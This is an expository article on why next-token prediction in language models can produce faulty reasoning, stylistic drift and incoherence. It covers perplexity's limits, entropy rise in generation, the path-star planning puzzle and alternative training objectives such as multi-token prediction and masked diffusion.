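# How next-token prediction goes wrong beyond factual errors: reasoning, style and coherence

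## Next-token prediction and the failures that fact-checking misses

A language model is a computer program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write their answers one fragment at a time. Their developers first train the model to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of human writing, a task called next-token prediction, and then train it further to act as an assistant. The resulting text is fluent and mostly accurate, but it can fail in ways that fact-checking will not reveal. An argument may not follow from its premises, a formal report may turn chatty halfway through, or a conclusion may contradict the introduction. Researchers disagree about how much these failures come from the prediction task itself and how much from the training text, the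 design of the network, the way software picks words from the model's probabilities, or the later training.

### How a model learns and how it writes

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or part of a word. The fragments "un", "der" and "stand", to take an example from *Context Collapse* (2026), may each be a token, which lets a model with a fixed vocabulary handle rare and compound words. Since the model gives a probability for each token in the light of the earlier ones, it also gives a probability for any whole text. The chain rule of probability says how. For a text r made of the tokens r₁ to rₙ,

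P(r) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁) = ∏ P(rᵢ | r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given".

Training raises these probabilities for text that people really wrote. It does this by lowering the prediction loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Suppose that after "The" a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, then "sat" 0.2, then "down" 0.5. The continuation "cat sat down" has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the losses of 2.30, 1.61 and 0.69 nats add up to about 4.6, the negative logarithm of 0.01. Scoring a text token by token therefore gives the same loss as scoring it whole. Even a perfect predictor would have an average loss above zero, because people can continue the same text in different ways. *Language Modeling is Monotone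 Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) splits the average loss into the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, and a remainder that measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one.

A language model's input comes from different sources in training and in generation, and much of the argument about next-token prediction depends on this difference. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the real text, even if it gave a wrong token the highest probability at an earlier position. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, calls this teacher forcing. When the model later writes, no correct text exists, so it adds each token it produces to the input for the next one, a process called autoregressive generation. The table shows both procedures for the sentence "The cat sat down", with a model that happens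 to draw "dog" as its first token.

| Step | Input in training | Token to predict | Input in generation | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | cat | The | dog |
| 2 | The cat | sat | The dog | barked |
| 3 | The cat sat | down | The dog barked | loudly |

If the model preferred "dog" during training, the loss at step 1 would be high, and the training algorithm would adjust the network's weights to make "cat" slightly more likely. Step 2 would still start from "The cat". During generation, "dog" stays in the input for later steps. That is harmless here, but a wrong token would stay in the input too, so errors can compound.

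The model outputs only probabilities, so a decoding method must also choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores before they are converted. Lowering it makes the draw more predictable, and raising it makes the draw more random. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with a vocabulary of only four words, the probability that "all" follows "So long and thanks for" is 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At 10, the four words are nearly equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

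Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Plain sampling produces odd sentences because the vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens, which are rare individually but together turn up fairly often. The same trained model can therefore write dull or strange text depending on the decoding method, which is chosen separately from training.

The first stage of training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Everything after that is post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two steps: further next-token training on example instructions with good responses, and then training on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a newer method that rewards a model for answers a computer can verify, as in mathematics and programming. Developers use these rewards to make reasoning models, which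 write a long stretch of intermediate work, called the chain of thought, before they answer. They still write it one token at a time. The first stage is also no longer always pure next-token prediction. According to *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026), major training runs have also used multi-token prediction, where extra parts of the network predict several future tokens at once.

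### Three families of failure

The following passage answers an imaginary request for a short encyclopedia entry.

> This paragraph gives only the anatomical evidence that whales are mammals and leaves out their behaviour. All mammals breathe air through lungs, and whales breathe air through lungs, so whales are mammals. A whale's flipper contains bones that correspond to those of the human arm. And honestly, a big blue whale is just silly, like, two city buses end to end and then some! Female whales nurse their calves with milk from mammary glands. As for behaviour, male humpbacks sing, and the males of one population share much the same song.

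A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find no errors. Whales are mammals, a large blue whale is longer than two buses, and humpbacks sing.

The second sentence nevertheless contains a bad argument. If crocodiles replace whales, the premises stay true, since crocodiles also breathe air through lungs, but the conclusion becomes false. The form of the argument therefore does not support its conclusion. The conclusion about whales is true for other reasons, one of which (the milk) appears three sentences later. A reasoning failure is a step of this kind, where the text presents a conclusion as following from premises that do not support it, even if the conclusion is true.

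The fourth sentence is a failure of style. Its content would more or less suit the entry, but it is written like a text message. Such a change in style is called stylistic drift when it happens gradually within one text or conversation and nobody asked for it. Another failure, style narrowing, occurs when many outputs are too alike, so it becomes visible only when somebody compares them. For example, a thousand people might ask for an entry on whales and all receive the same opening, layout and comparison with buses, though each entry may be perfectly good on its own.

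A text is coherent when its parts agree with each other and with its purpose. The last sentence makes the passage incoherent because it turns to behaviour, which the opening ruled out. Neither statement about whales is false. An editor has to compare the first sentence with the sixth to see the problem, and in a novel or a week-long conversation the two might be a hundred thousand words apart.

The families partly overlap. A proof that assumes a number is even and later treats it as odd fails both as reasoning and as a coherent text. An encyclopedia doesn't help find failures in any of the families, because finding them requires comparing a passage with another part of the same text, with the request, or with other texts.

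### Five possible causes and a test

Several other explanations fit these failures as well as next-token prediction does. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) separates three influences on a model's behaviour: the task it trains on, the text it trains on, and its architecture, meaning the design of the network and so the computations it can perform. The division comes from the psychologist John Anderson, who in 1990 characterised the problem facing any cognitive system by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside because they conjectured that the much longer prediction stage does more to shape a model. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but it is harder to defend now that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records, a growing share of the improvement in models comes from post-training and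 from extra computation at the time of use. Adding post-training, and sampling for the reasons given above, makes five candidates: the objective (here, the next-token loss of the first training stage), training data, architecture, sampling and post-training.

Several causes could explain a chatty sentence about buses in an entry that opens formally, and the sentence alone is not enough to identify which one was responsible. Predicting one token at a time might favour a smooth next phrase over a consistent entry. The training data may contain many web pages whose writers change register mid-paragraph, in which case the model has imitated them well. The architecture may make poor use of the formal opening once it is far from the current token. A high temperature could have produced an unlikely "And honestly", after which a breezy continuation was probable. Or the people who judged answers during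 post-training may have liked some enthusiasm.

A researcher can test whether next-token prediction causes a failure by changing only the training objective and keeping the data, network, sampling rule and any post-training the same. If the failure persists, next-token prediction was not necessary for it. If it goes away, the objective played a part, though possibly only in combination with a particular kind of data or network. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) came close to running this test in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, using a small path-finding puzzle. Two different architectures failed after ordinary training, but some models succeeded on easier versions of the puzzle when training no longer revealed the earlier part of the answer. The comparison did not isolate the objective, because those models also generated their answers without their own earlier tokens as input.

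*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025), a survey of other approaches, attributes a range of weaknesses to the next-token objective, including greedy decoding, accumulating errors, tokens that are the wrong size for ideas, and heavy computation. But greedy decoding is a sampling rule that anyone can switch off without retraining the model. Much of the computation the survey describes comes from the attention mechanism, which is part of the architecture. Token size depends on how developers split the text beforehand, and a different objective could use the same tokens. The survey may still be right about some of these weaknesses, but each would need to be tested by experiment.

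### The chain-rule defence

There is also a general argument that next-token prediction is not at fault in principle, because the chain rule of probability lets it reproduce any distribution over texts. This is a reply to the common criticism that a system that writes one word at a time cannot plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan state the reply as a formal fact, then question how much it proves. Suppose the distribution is the collected output of a careful logician who never contradicts herself. For every possible opening, it fixes the probability of each next token. A predictor that gives exactly those probabilities, sampled one token at a time, would produce the logician's texts at the same frequencies. It would never begin the bad inference about whales, because no text in the distribution continues that way, and its choice of a first word would already reflect everything that had to come later.

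The argument correctly shows that writing from left to right doesn't rule out good reasoning or a coherent plan. But it shows only that a suitable predictor exists. It puts no upper limit on the computation that predictor needs and provides no way to find one.

Some texts are hard to generate one token at a time because predicting the next token takes too much computation. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer who can work in any order can easily produce true sentences of this form by choosing some primes, multiplying them, and then filling in the product. A left-to-right predictor gets the product first and must factor it, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for large enough numbers. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their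 Alternatives*, proved more generally that for some distributions, scoring a finished text is quick, but the next-token probabilities are too hard even to approximate well. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, more data and training do not help unless the network's size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Mazor and colleagues showed that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), then for some distributions that are easy to sample from, every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

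These results concern worst cases built around hard puzzles, but Lin and colleagues point out that logical inference in general is among the hard problems, so the limit could matter for long, complicated arguments. It has little to do with the whale passage, because noticing that crocodiles also have lungs takes very little computation.

A second gap appears when the true distribution lies outside the family of models that a network can represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the family includes the true distribution, next-token training approaches it with enough data, and the guarantee on quality does not weaken as texts get longer. If the family does not include it, training can pick a model far worse than the best one available, by a factor that grows with length. The paper proves that every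 objective that adds up losses token by token has this growth in the worst case. A different statistical method avoids it with the same data and the same family of models, but requires too much computation to use in practice. The growth can therefore be attributed to the objective, though only when the network cannot represent the true distribution.

Even if the model family contains a good predictor, training may miss it and settle on a shortcut that predicts most tokens well, as happened in Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle.

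The best theoretical case for next-token prediction goes well beyond the chain rule. Cao and Vempala consider a simple checking program that looks at windows of k tokens and tries to tell a model's text from its training text, for example by testing whether each step of a calculation is right. Suppose the program has an advantage α, the difference between how often it flags the model's text and how often it flags the training text. Making the continuations it flags less probable then lowers the model's average loss per token by at least α²/4k. So once a modest increase in the network's size can no longer lower the loss by a worthwhile amount, no checker of that size can have much of an advantage, even if nobody knows what the checker is. Lowering the loss far enough removes the detectable differences in every window, however long the document.

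The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind most current models, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at a given size. The network it proves to exist may also need a running time exponential in k. Success in the theorem means resembling the training text, so if the people who wrote that text sometimes infer that an animal is a mammal because it has lungs, a model that matches them perfectly will make the same mistake just as often.

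## Why a low prediction loss can hide faulty reasoning and incoherence

No trained model matches human text perfectly, and two models with almost the same prediction loss can fall short in very different ways. The loss adds up one number per token, so a token that decides an argument gets the same weight as one that finishes a stock phrase.

### The price of one wrong word

Suppose a report on a drug trial is 1,000 tokens long and a model predicts it with an average loss of 2 nats per token, or 2,000 nats in total. The report concludes that the drug did "not" reduce deaths. A model whose prediction reflects the trial results gives this "not" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05 nats. A second model, whose other predictions are identical, gives it a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.00 nats. The difference of about 2.9 nats (ln 19) raises the total loss by 0.15%. Yet if the second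 model wrote the sentence itself, it would leave out the "not" about 19 times in 20 and report the result backwards.

The second model could make up the difference with an improvement that no reader would notice. If it raised the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by 0.3%, say from 0.1350 to 0.1354, it would reduce its total loss by the same 2.9 nats. Slightly better guesses about commas and spelling might be enough. Confident mistakes increase the loss more because it is logarithmic, but even a probability of one in a million for "not" would add less than 14 nats, or 0.7% of the total.

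A model can copy a string of 0s and 1s wrongly and still have an average loss near zero on it, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Suppose a transformer of a common type, using greedy decoding, can copy every opening stretch of some endless string with certainty. Then for every long enough stretch, there is another string of the same length that it copies wrongly, and its average loss on that string approaches zero as the length grows. In their tests, the first string was all 0s and the second was all 0s except for a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's predictions for the two became more alike, and it became less likely to write the final 1. This happened in a small model trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The mistake comes from the architecture, which can barely distinguish the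 two long strings, and averaging the loss over the whole string hides it.

The loss also mixes accuracy with confidence. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its preferred answer the same probability c. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its average loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.999 has a loss of 0.69 nats, about the same as assigning 50% to each of two outcomes. A model that is right only 80% of the time, with a confidence of 0.8, has a lower loss of 0.50 nats, so choosing between them by loss would favor the less accurate model.

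### A model that is 99% noise

A good loss is even compatible with writing almost nothing but gibberish. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an example that they credit to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. It concerns images, but the arithmetic carries over to text. Let p be a good model and q a model that draws every token at random. Before each document, a combined model picks p with probability 0.01 or q with probability 0.99, and uses its pick throughout. The probability it gives to a text x is

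0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x).

Taking negative logarithms shows that the combined model's loss on a document exceeds the good model's by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the document is. This maximum is 0.23% of the loss for the drug report and about 0.002% for a novel of 100,000 tokens, even though 99% of the documents that the combined model writes are noise.

Teacher forcing explains how both can be true. At each step, the combined model's prediction is an average of p's and q's predictions, weighted by how well each has predicted the text so far. Suppose q assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens, giving it a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while p's loss is 2 nats per token. The table covers the first three tokens of a real document.

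| Token of the real document | Weight on the good model beforehand | Extra loss from the noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.59 |
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.999998 | 0.000002 |

One real token raises the weight on the good model from 1% to nearly 99%, because the random generator would hardly ever have produced it. After that, the noise adds almost nothing to the loss. When the combined model writes from scratch, there is no real text to rule out the noise. Its first token is random 99 times in 100, and that token then counts as evidence for the random generator.

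A prompt has the same effect as the real opening. Theis and colleagues show that, given a real input, the combined model's predictions are nearly identical to the good model's, so it would make a decent chatbot as long as the user wrote first. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant for which a prompt helps less. This model starts out writing well, but at each word it has a 1-in-T chance of switching permanently to random words, where T is the length of the document. With T = 1,000, this adds about 0.001 nats per word to the loss, or 1 nat for the whole document. Even with a good prompt, 63% of the model's 1,000-word documents would turn into gibberish before the end.

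Ordinary training is unlikely to leave either model as it is, because changing a single probability would remove the noise and lower the loss by up to 4.6 nats per document in one case and 1 nat in the other. The examples prove that a low loss does not guarantee good text, but only experiments can show whether a low loss also hides failures in real models this way.

### What average perplexity misses in trained models

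Researchers usually report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of 7.39, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven tokens at each step. The wrong prediction in the drug report would raise the perplexity to 7.41.

Results on long documents are good evidence that this average can fail to measure an entire ability. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared LLaMA2, which can use only 4,096 tokens of input, with models built for much longer inputs, and found their perplexities comparable. Evidently, a model can predict most of a long document well with access to only a small part of it at a time.

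Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to a minority of tokens. They measured each token's probability twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the most recent part. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became more than 7.4 times as probable (a gain of 2 nats) with the full text. The difficulty of using distant text is thus concentrated in a few places, which also matters for whether errors must compound exponentially with length.

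They then computed perplexity on the key tokens alone, a measure called LongPPL. Key tokens are those that pass this test and also have a probability above 0.135 given the full text. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. If lower perplexity goes with better performance, the correlation between the two should be close to −1. Across models, the correlation was much closer to −1 for LongPPL than for ordinary perplexity.

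| Benchmark of long-text ability | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

The share of key tokens depends heavily on the definition. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) counted only tokens that are easy to predict with the full text and much harder without it. These made up 1.42% of tokens in government reports, or about 466 in a sequence of 32,000. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted any improvement and found that doubling the available text helped over 40% of tokens in almost every setting. Average perplexity does not separate the small benefit that distant text gives many tokens from the large benefit it gives a few.

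Fang and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by also changing the training loss. While training Llama 2 7B further on books, they multiplied each token's loss by up to five, depending on how much the distant text helped to predict that token. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, which tests whether a model can find a particular line in a long input, compared with 24% under equal weighting. When the training text was scientific papers, the score rose only from 14% to 16%. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) also suspect that equal weighting contributes to poor use of long inputs. Fang and colleagues' result is evidence against equal weighting, but not against next-token prediction itself, because both of the losses they compared are next-token losses.

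Finding a distant line is very different from judging an argument, and ordinary perplexity may be the better guide for short arguments. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing a chain of thought, using Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well they worked, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. These chains were short, so they contained little distant text for LongPPL to pick out.

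Researchers have also used perplexity to judge generated text, on the theory that good text should be about as surprising to a model as human writing is. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) built a counterexample with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. They drew the first 15% of each text's tokens at random, then chose the rest to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to the human figure. The result was gibberish, but its perplexity differed from the human figure by only 0.05, because the very surprising tokens at the start and the predictable ones later averaged out. The difference was 1.54 for text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the likelier tokens. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, the gibberish scored 0.06 out of 1 and the nucleus-sampled text 0.94. The counterexample shows that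 perplexity can fail as a grade for finished text, but it does not show that a model with a low training loss would write gibberish.

### Rising entropy in long generated texts

Perplexity on human text is also a poor measure of how well a model continues its own writing. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found that perplexity does not capture how errors accumulate during generation. Braverman and colleagues had earlier measured one symptom, a rise in entropy as a model generates text. A model's entropy is the average loss it would have on tokens drawn from its own probabilities, so it is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. In a well-fitted model, entropy during generation should stay level and match the loss on human text.

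In all four models tested, predictions of the next word became less certain as the models generated longer text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, as if it were choosing from about 24 equally likely words. By the 700th word of its own text, the equivalent figure was 61.2. The smallest rise among the four models was from 28.1 to 34.7.

Larger models have barely improved on this. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, but entropy kept rising on the text they generated. For articles and stories, this gap shrank very slowly with scale. At the rate the paper's theory predicts for stories, cutting it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much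 data. The gap shrank faster for programs, possibly because ordinary writing has a longer tail of rare words and ideas. However much text a model trains on, some of these will appear only once in its training data, and if the model produces one, it has little basis for predicting the next token.

Chatbots seldom ramble like this because their developers counteract it. Lowering the temperature and post-training on example instructions both reduce entropy, but they also raise the loss on human text. In the largest models, post-training pushed entropy below the loss, which made their next-token predictions overconfident. A model that can write a long, orderly answer may therefore predict human text less well than the base model it came from. A modest cut in temperature can close the average gap between entropy and loss without retraining, so the drift is partly a result of how people sample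 from the model.

### The case that the remaining loss rewards reasoning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern also points out that reasoning errors add very little to the loss in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a well-known argument for next-token prediction written in response to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The essay follows a model through training and measures its loss in bits per character, where a bit is 0.69 nats. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning words lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

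After that the gains become very small. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit of loss, which is less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern puts errors such as calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead, at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He estimates that people can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, at least 0.4 better than a model at this stage. A model that has already learned grammar and style can close that gap only by learning skills such as keeping track of who is dead or seeing where an essay is heading.

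This claim is hard to fault in the limit. If the results in the drug report make "not" nearly certain, a model that gives it a probability of 0.05 can still lower its loss by raising that probability, so an ideal predictor must give it a high one. Some people went further and argued that an ideal predictor would complete "The solution to alignment is:" with a real solution to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) disputes this. The best prediction of human text is what a person would probably have written next, which need not be correct.

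The argument explains less well how a model would reach the limit. The remaining loss also comes from obscure names, facts and quotations, and saving 2.9 nats on a memorised quotation lowers the total as much as saving 2.9 nats on "not". Gwern says in the essay that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or might need more text than exists, but took GPT-3's abilities as a sign that neither problem had stopped progress.

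Later results support Gwern's optimism over large increases in scale. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that accuracy on several popular benchmarks improves with the training budget along a simple curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) counters that no single type of curve fits every task, and that averaging the token losses discards information needed to forecast performance. Both can be right, because most abilities may improve together when the loss falls a long way, while a 0.15% difference in loss between two models is little help in deciding which one reasons better.

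Developers now use rewards for verifiable answers in post-training, and these rewards depend on the final answer rather than on an average over all tokens. If a missing "not" makes the final answer wrong, the model loses the whole reward, however well it predicted the other 999 tokens.

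## Shortcuts learned in training and the failure to plan ahead

A model can also lower its prediction loss by learning a rule that works only when the correct answer is part of its input. Teacher forcing allows this because it gives the model the real earlier tokens during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their path-finding puzzle, the path-star task, to show that a model can rely on such a rule so heavily that it never learns to plan.

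### A puzzle with one hard step

In the puzzle, several paths of equal length lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the path that reaches a given goal. Suppose there are two paths, M → K → T → B and M → R → D → W. The model gets the edges in random order (T→B, M→R, K→T, D→W, M→K, R→D), followed by the start M and the goal W. The correct answer is M, R, D, W.

The puzzle is easy to solve backward from the goal, W. The only edge into W comes from D, and the only edge into D comes from R, so the path must go through R. In training, however, the model predicts the path from the start. The table lists each prediction after M, along with the edges that leave the last node of the answer so far.

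| Answer so far | Node to predict | Edges that begin at the last node |
|---|---|---|
| M | R | M→K and M→R |
| M, R | D | R→D |
| M, R, D | W | D→W |

To predict D and W, the model only needs to find the one edge that begins at the last node and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was stopping at its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut doesn't use the goal, and it doesn't help the model predict R, because two edges begin at M.

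Once the model has learned the shortcut, its loss on D and W is close to zero, so only R can still push it towards the backward route. To predict R correctly, the model must chain two look-ups, from W to D and from D to R. If either one is wrong, it arrives at an arbitrary node. A partial solution therefore predicts R no better than a coin toss, which leaves training with hardly any of the small improvements it relies on.

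The search also grows exponentially with the length of the path. With ten candidate operations for each look-up, a path that needs four look-ups has 10,000 possible combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge an exception for networks biased towards repeating one operation. Such a network would have only ten combinations to try, because every look-up in this puzzle is the same.

### Results and controls

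For each shape of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples with randomly numbered nodes, then tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. To measure how often the models used the shortcut, they gave each model a random first step and checked whether it followed that branch to its end, even if the branch led away from the goal. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent.

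| Branches and nodes per path | Random guess | Ordinary training | Use of the shortcut | Target reversed | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 branches, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 branches, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 branches, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 branches, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

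After ordinary training, accuracy was close to 1/d for a graph with d branches, the same as picking a branch at random. Mamba did no better, with 48.5% on the smallest graph and 20.2% with five branches, so the failure does not depend on attention. The graph with 20 branches is a different case because the models struggled to fit even the training examples.

Next-token accuracy would hide most of this failure. On the smallest graph, a model that guesses the first step and then uses the shortcut predicts 87.5% of the nodes after the start correctly when it is given the correct earlier nodes, as in training, but only half of the paths it generates on its own are right. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with very few mistakes, so errors do not build up along the path.

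They conclude that checking and backtracking afterwards cannot recover a plan that the model never learned. This claim is too strong for the puzzle itself, because a program could make the model start with each possible first step in turn and keep the answer that reaches the goal. It is more convincing for problems with thousands of possible first steps or no easy way to check an answer.

Reversing the target removes the hard step, because when the model writes W, D, R, M, each node after W is the only one with an edge into the node before it. This is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the objective alone does not cause the failure. The failure here comes from combining that objective with text in which a decision comes before the information that settles it. A milder version of the problem appeared in three-digit addition, which a small transformer learned from fewer examples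 when it wrote the last digit of the sum first.

The other control replaced the revealed answer with dummy tokens, which made copying impossible. GPT-2 Large then solved several graph shapes, but the small transformer solved only the simplest and Mamba solved none. On the graph with five branches, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if it was working back from the goal. The shortcut had evidently kept GPT-2 Large from learning a solution it was capable of learning. However, hiding the answer also makes training much harder and changes how the model generates text.

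### Objectives that look further ahead

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, ran a cleaner test of the objective. They used multi-token prediction, with one output layer for each future token. For a model that predicts k tokens ahead, the loss at position t is

−(1/k) × Σ ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), summed over m = 1 to k,

where pₘ is the output layer for the token m places ahead. With k = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For generation, Huang and colleagues used only the first output layer and produced one token at a time, exactly as with an ordinary model.

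In the example above, a model with k = 2 must predict both R and D when the answer so far is just M. No edge runs from M to D, so the model can't find D by copying a single edge. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, predicting even one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data the model had.

Blocking the shortcut explains only part of the benefit of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also used a binary tree, which branches at every intermediate node, so the revealed answer never determines the next node. Next-token models began to learn this task with more data or parameters, but multi-token models still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token training.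 On Countdown, which asks for a series of sums that turns given numbers into a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

They also proved how the backward solution arises in a simplified two-layer transformer. Take the short path M → R → W, where the model must predict R. In the learned solution, the first layer attends to the goal W, and the second layer looks up the node with an edge into W. The extra output layer is trained to predict W directly from the first layer's output, so the first layer learns to attend to W even if the second layer does nothing useful yet. The second layer then only has to learn the look-up. Under next-token training, each layer's part of the solution lowers the loss only if the other layer has already learned its part.

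The proof covers only graphs with two paths of three nodes, but Huang and colleagues observed the same attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five branches. Multi-token prediction is less reliable when data are scarce. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) tested it on three graph shapes with the original 200,000 examples, and it did not solve all three. Their own method was close to 100% accurate on all three, including one with seven branches of seven nodes.

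Next-latent prediction keeps the next-token loss and also trains a small extra network to predict the model's next hidden state from the current one and the next token. Hidden states are the lists of numbers from which the model calculates its token probabilities. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, the hidden state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the rest of the text. An ordinary transformer has no such guarantee, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens when they become useful instead of preparing in advance. Predicting hidden states also provides a more informative training target than a single correct token, since each hidden state determines a whole set of probabilities.

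The table compares three objectives at their shortest range. The Countdown results come from a different version of the task from Huang and colleagues'. The results in the other columns come from 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text.

| Training objective | Countdown accuracy | Average on language benchmarks | Perplexity on web text | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
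| Next token only | 33.1% | 58.8% | 10.52 | 3.09 |
| One extra token | 39.2% | 58.7% | 10.90 | 2.80 |
| Next hidden state | 54.8% | 58.8% | 10.83 | 3.09 |

Looking eight steps ahead raised Countdown accuracy to 57.3% with extra tokens and 58.7% with hidden states, but nearly halved training speed. Next-latent prediction also increased the parameters used in training from 1.32 to 1.40 billion, though the extra ones are not needed for generation. Its best average on the language benchmarks was 59.2%, achieved when looking two steps ahead. At this scale, changing the training objective greatly improves accuracy on a planning puzzle but barely affects performance on general language tasks.

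Masked diffusion departs further from next-token prediction. During training, the model sees a text with randomly chosen tokens hidden and predicts them from the rest, including what comes later. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on graphs with five branches. The diffusion models reached nearly 100%, against about 20% for the next-token models.

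However, among eight runs that differed only in their random starting point, some solved the task and others stalled. Only filling in the path backwards from the goal gives a strong training signal, and hiding tokens at random spreads training over every possible order. Diffusion also solved nearly all Sudoku puzzles, where ordinary models solved none, but it did worse at inferring a linear rule from 20 examples. With 20 input variables, ordinary models had almost no error, while standard diffusion was unstable and often failed to find the rule. Good results can also take about as many passes through the network as there are tokens, which removes the speed advantage of filling in many at once. Diffusion thus suits problems with no natural reading order, but it loses some of the strengths of left-to-right training.

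### Originality and contrived plots

The same shortcut may make a model's output less original. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes the joke must think of the punchline before writing the question, although the punchline comes last. The researchers based a task called sibling discovery on this structure.

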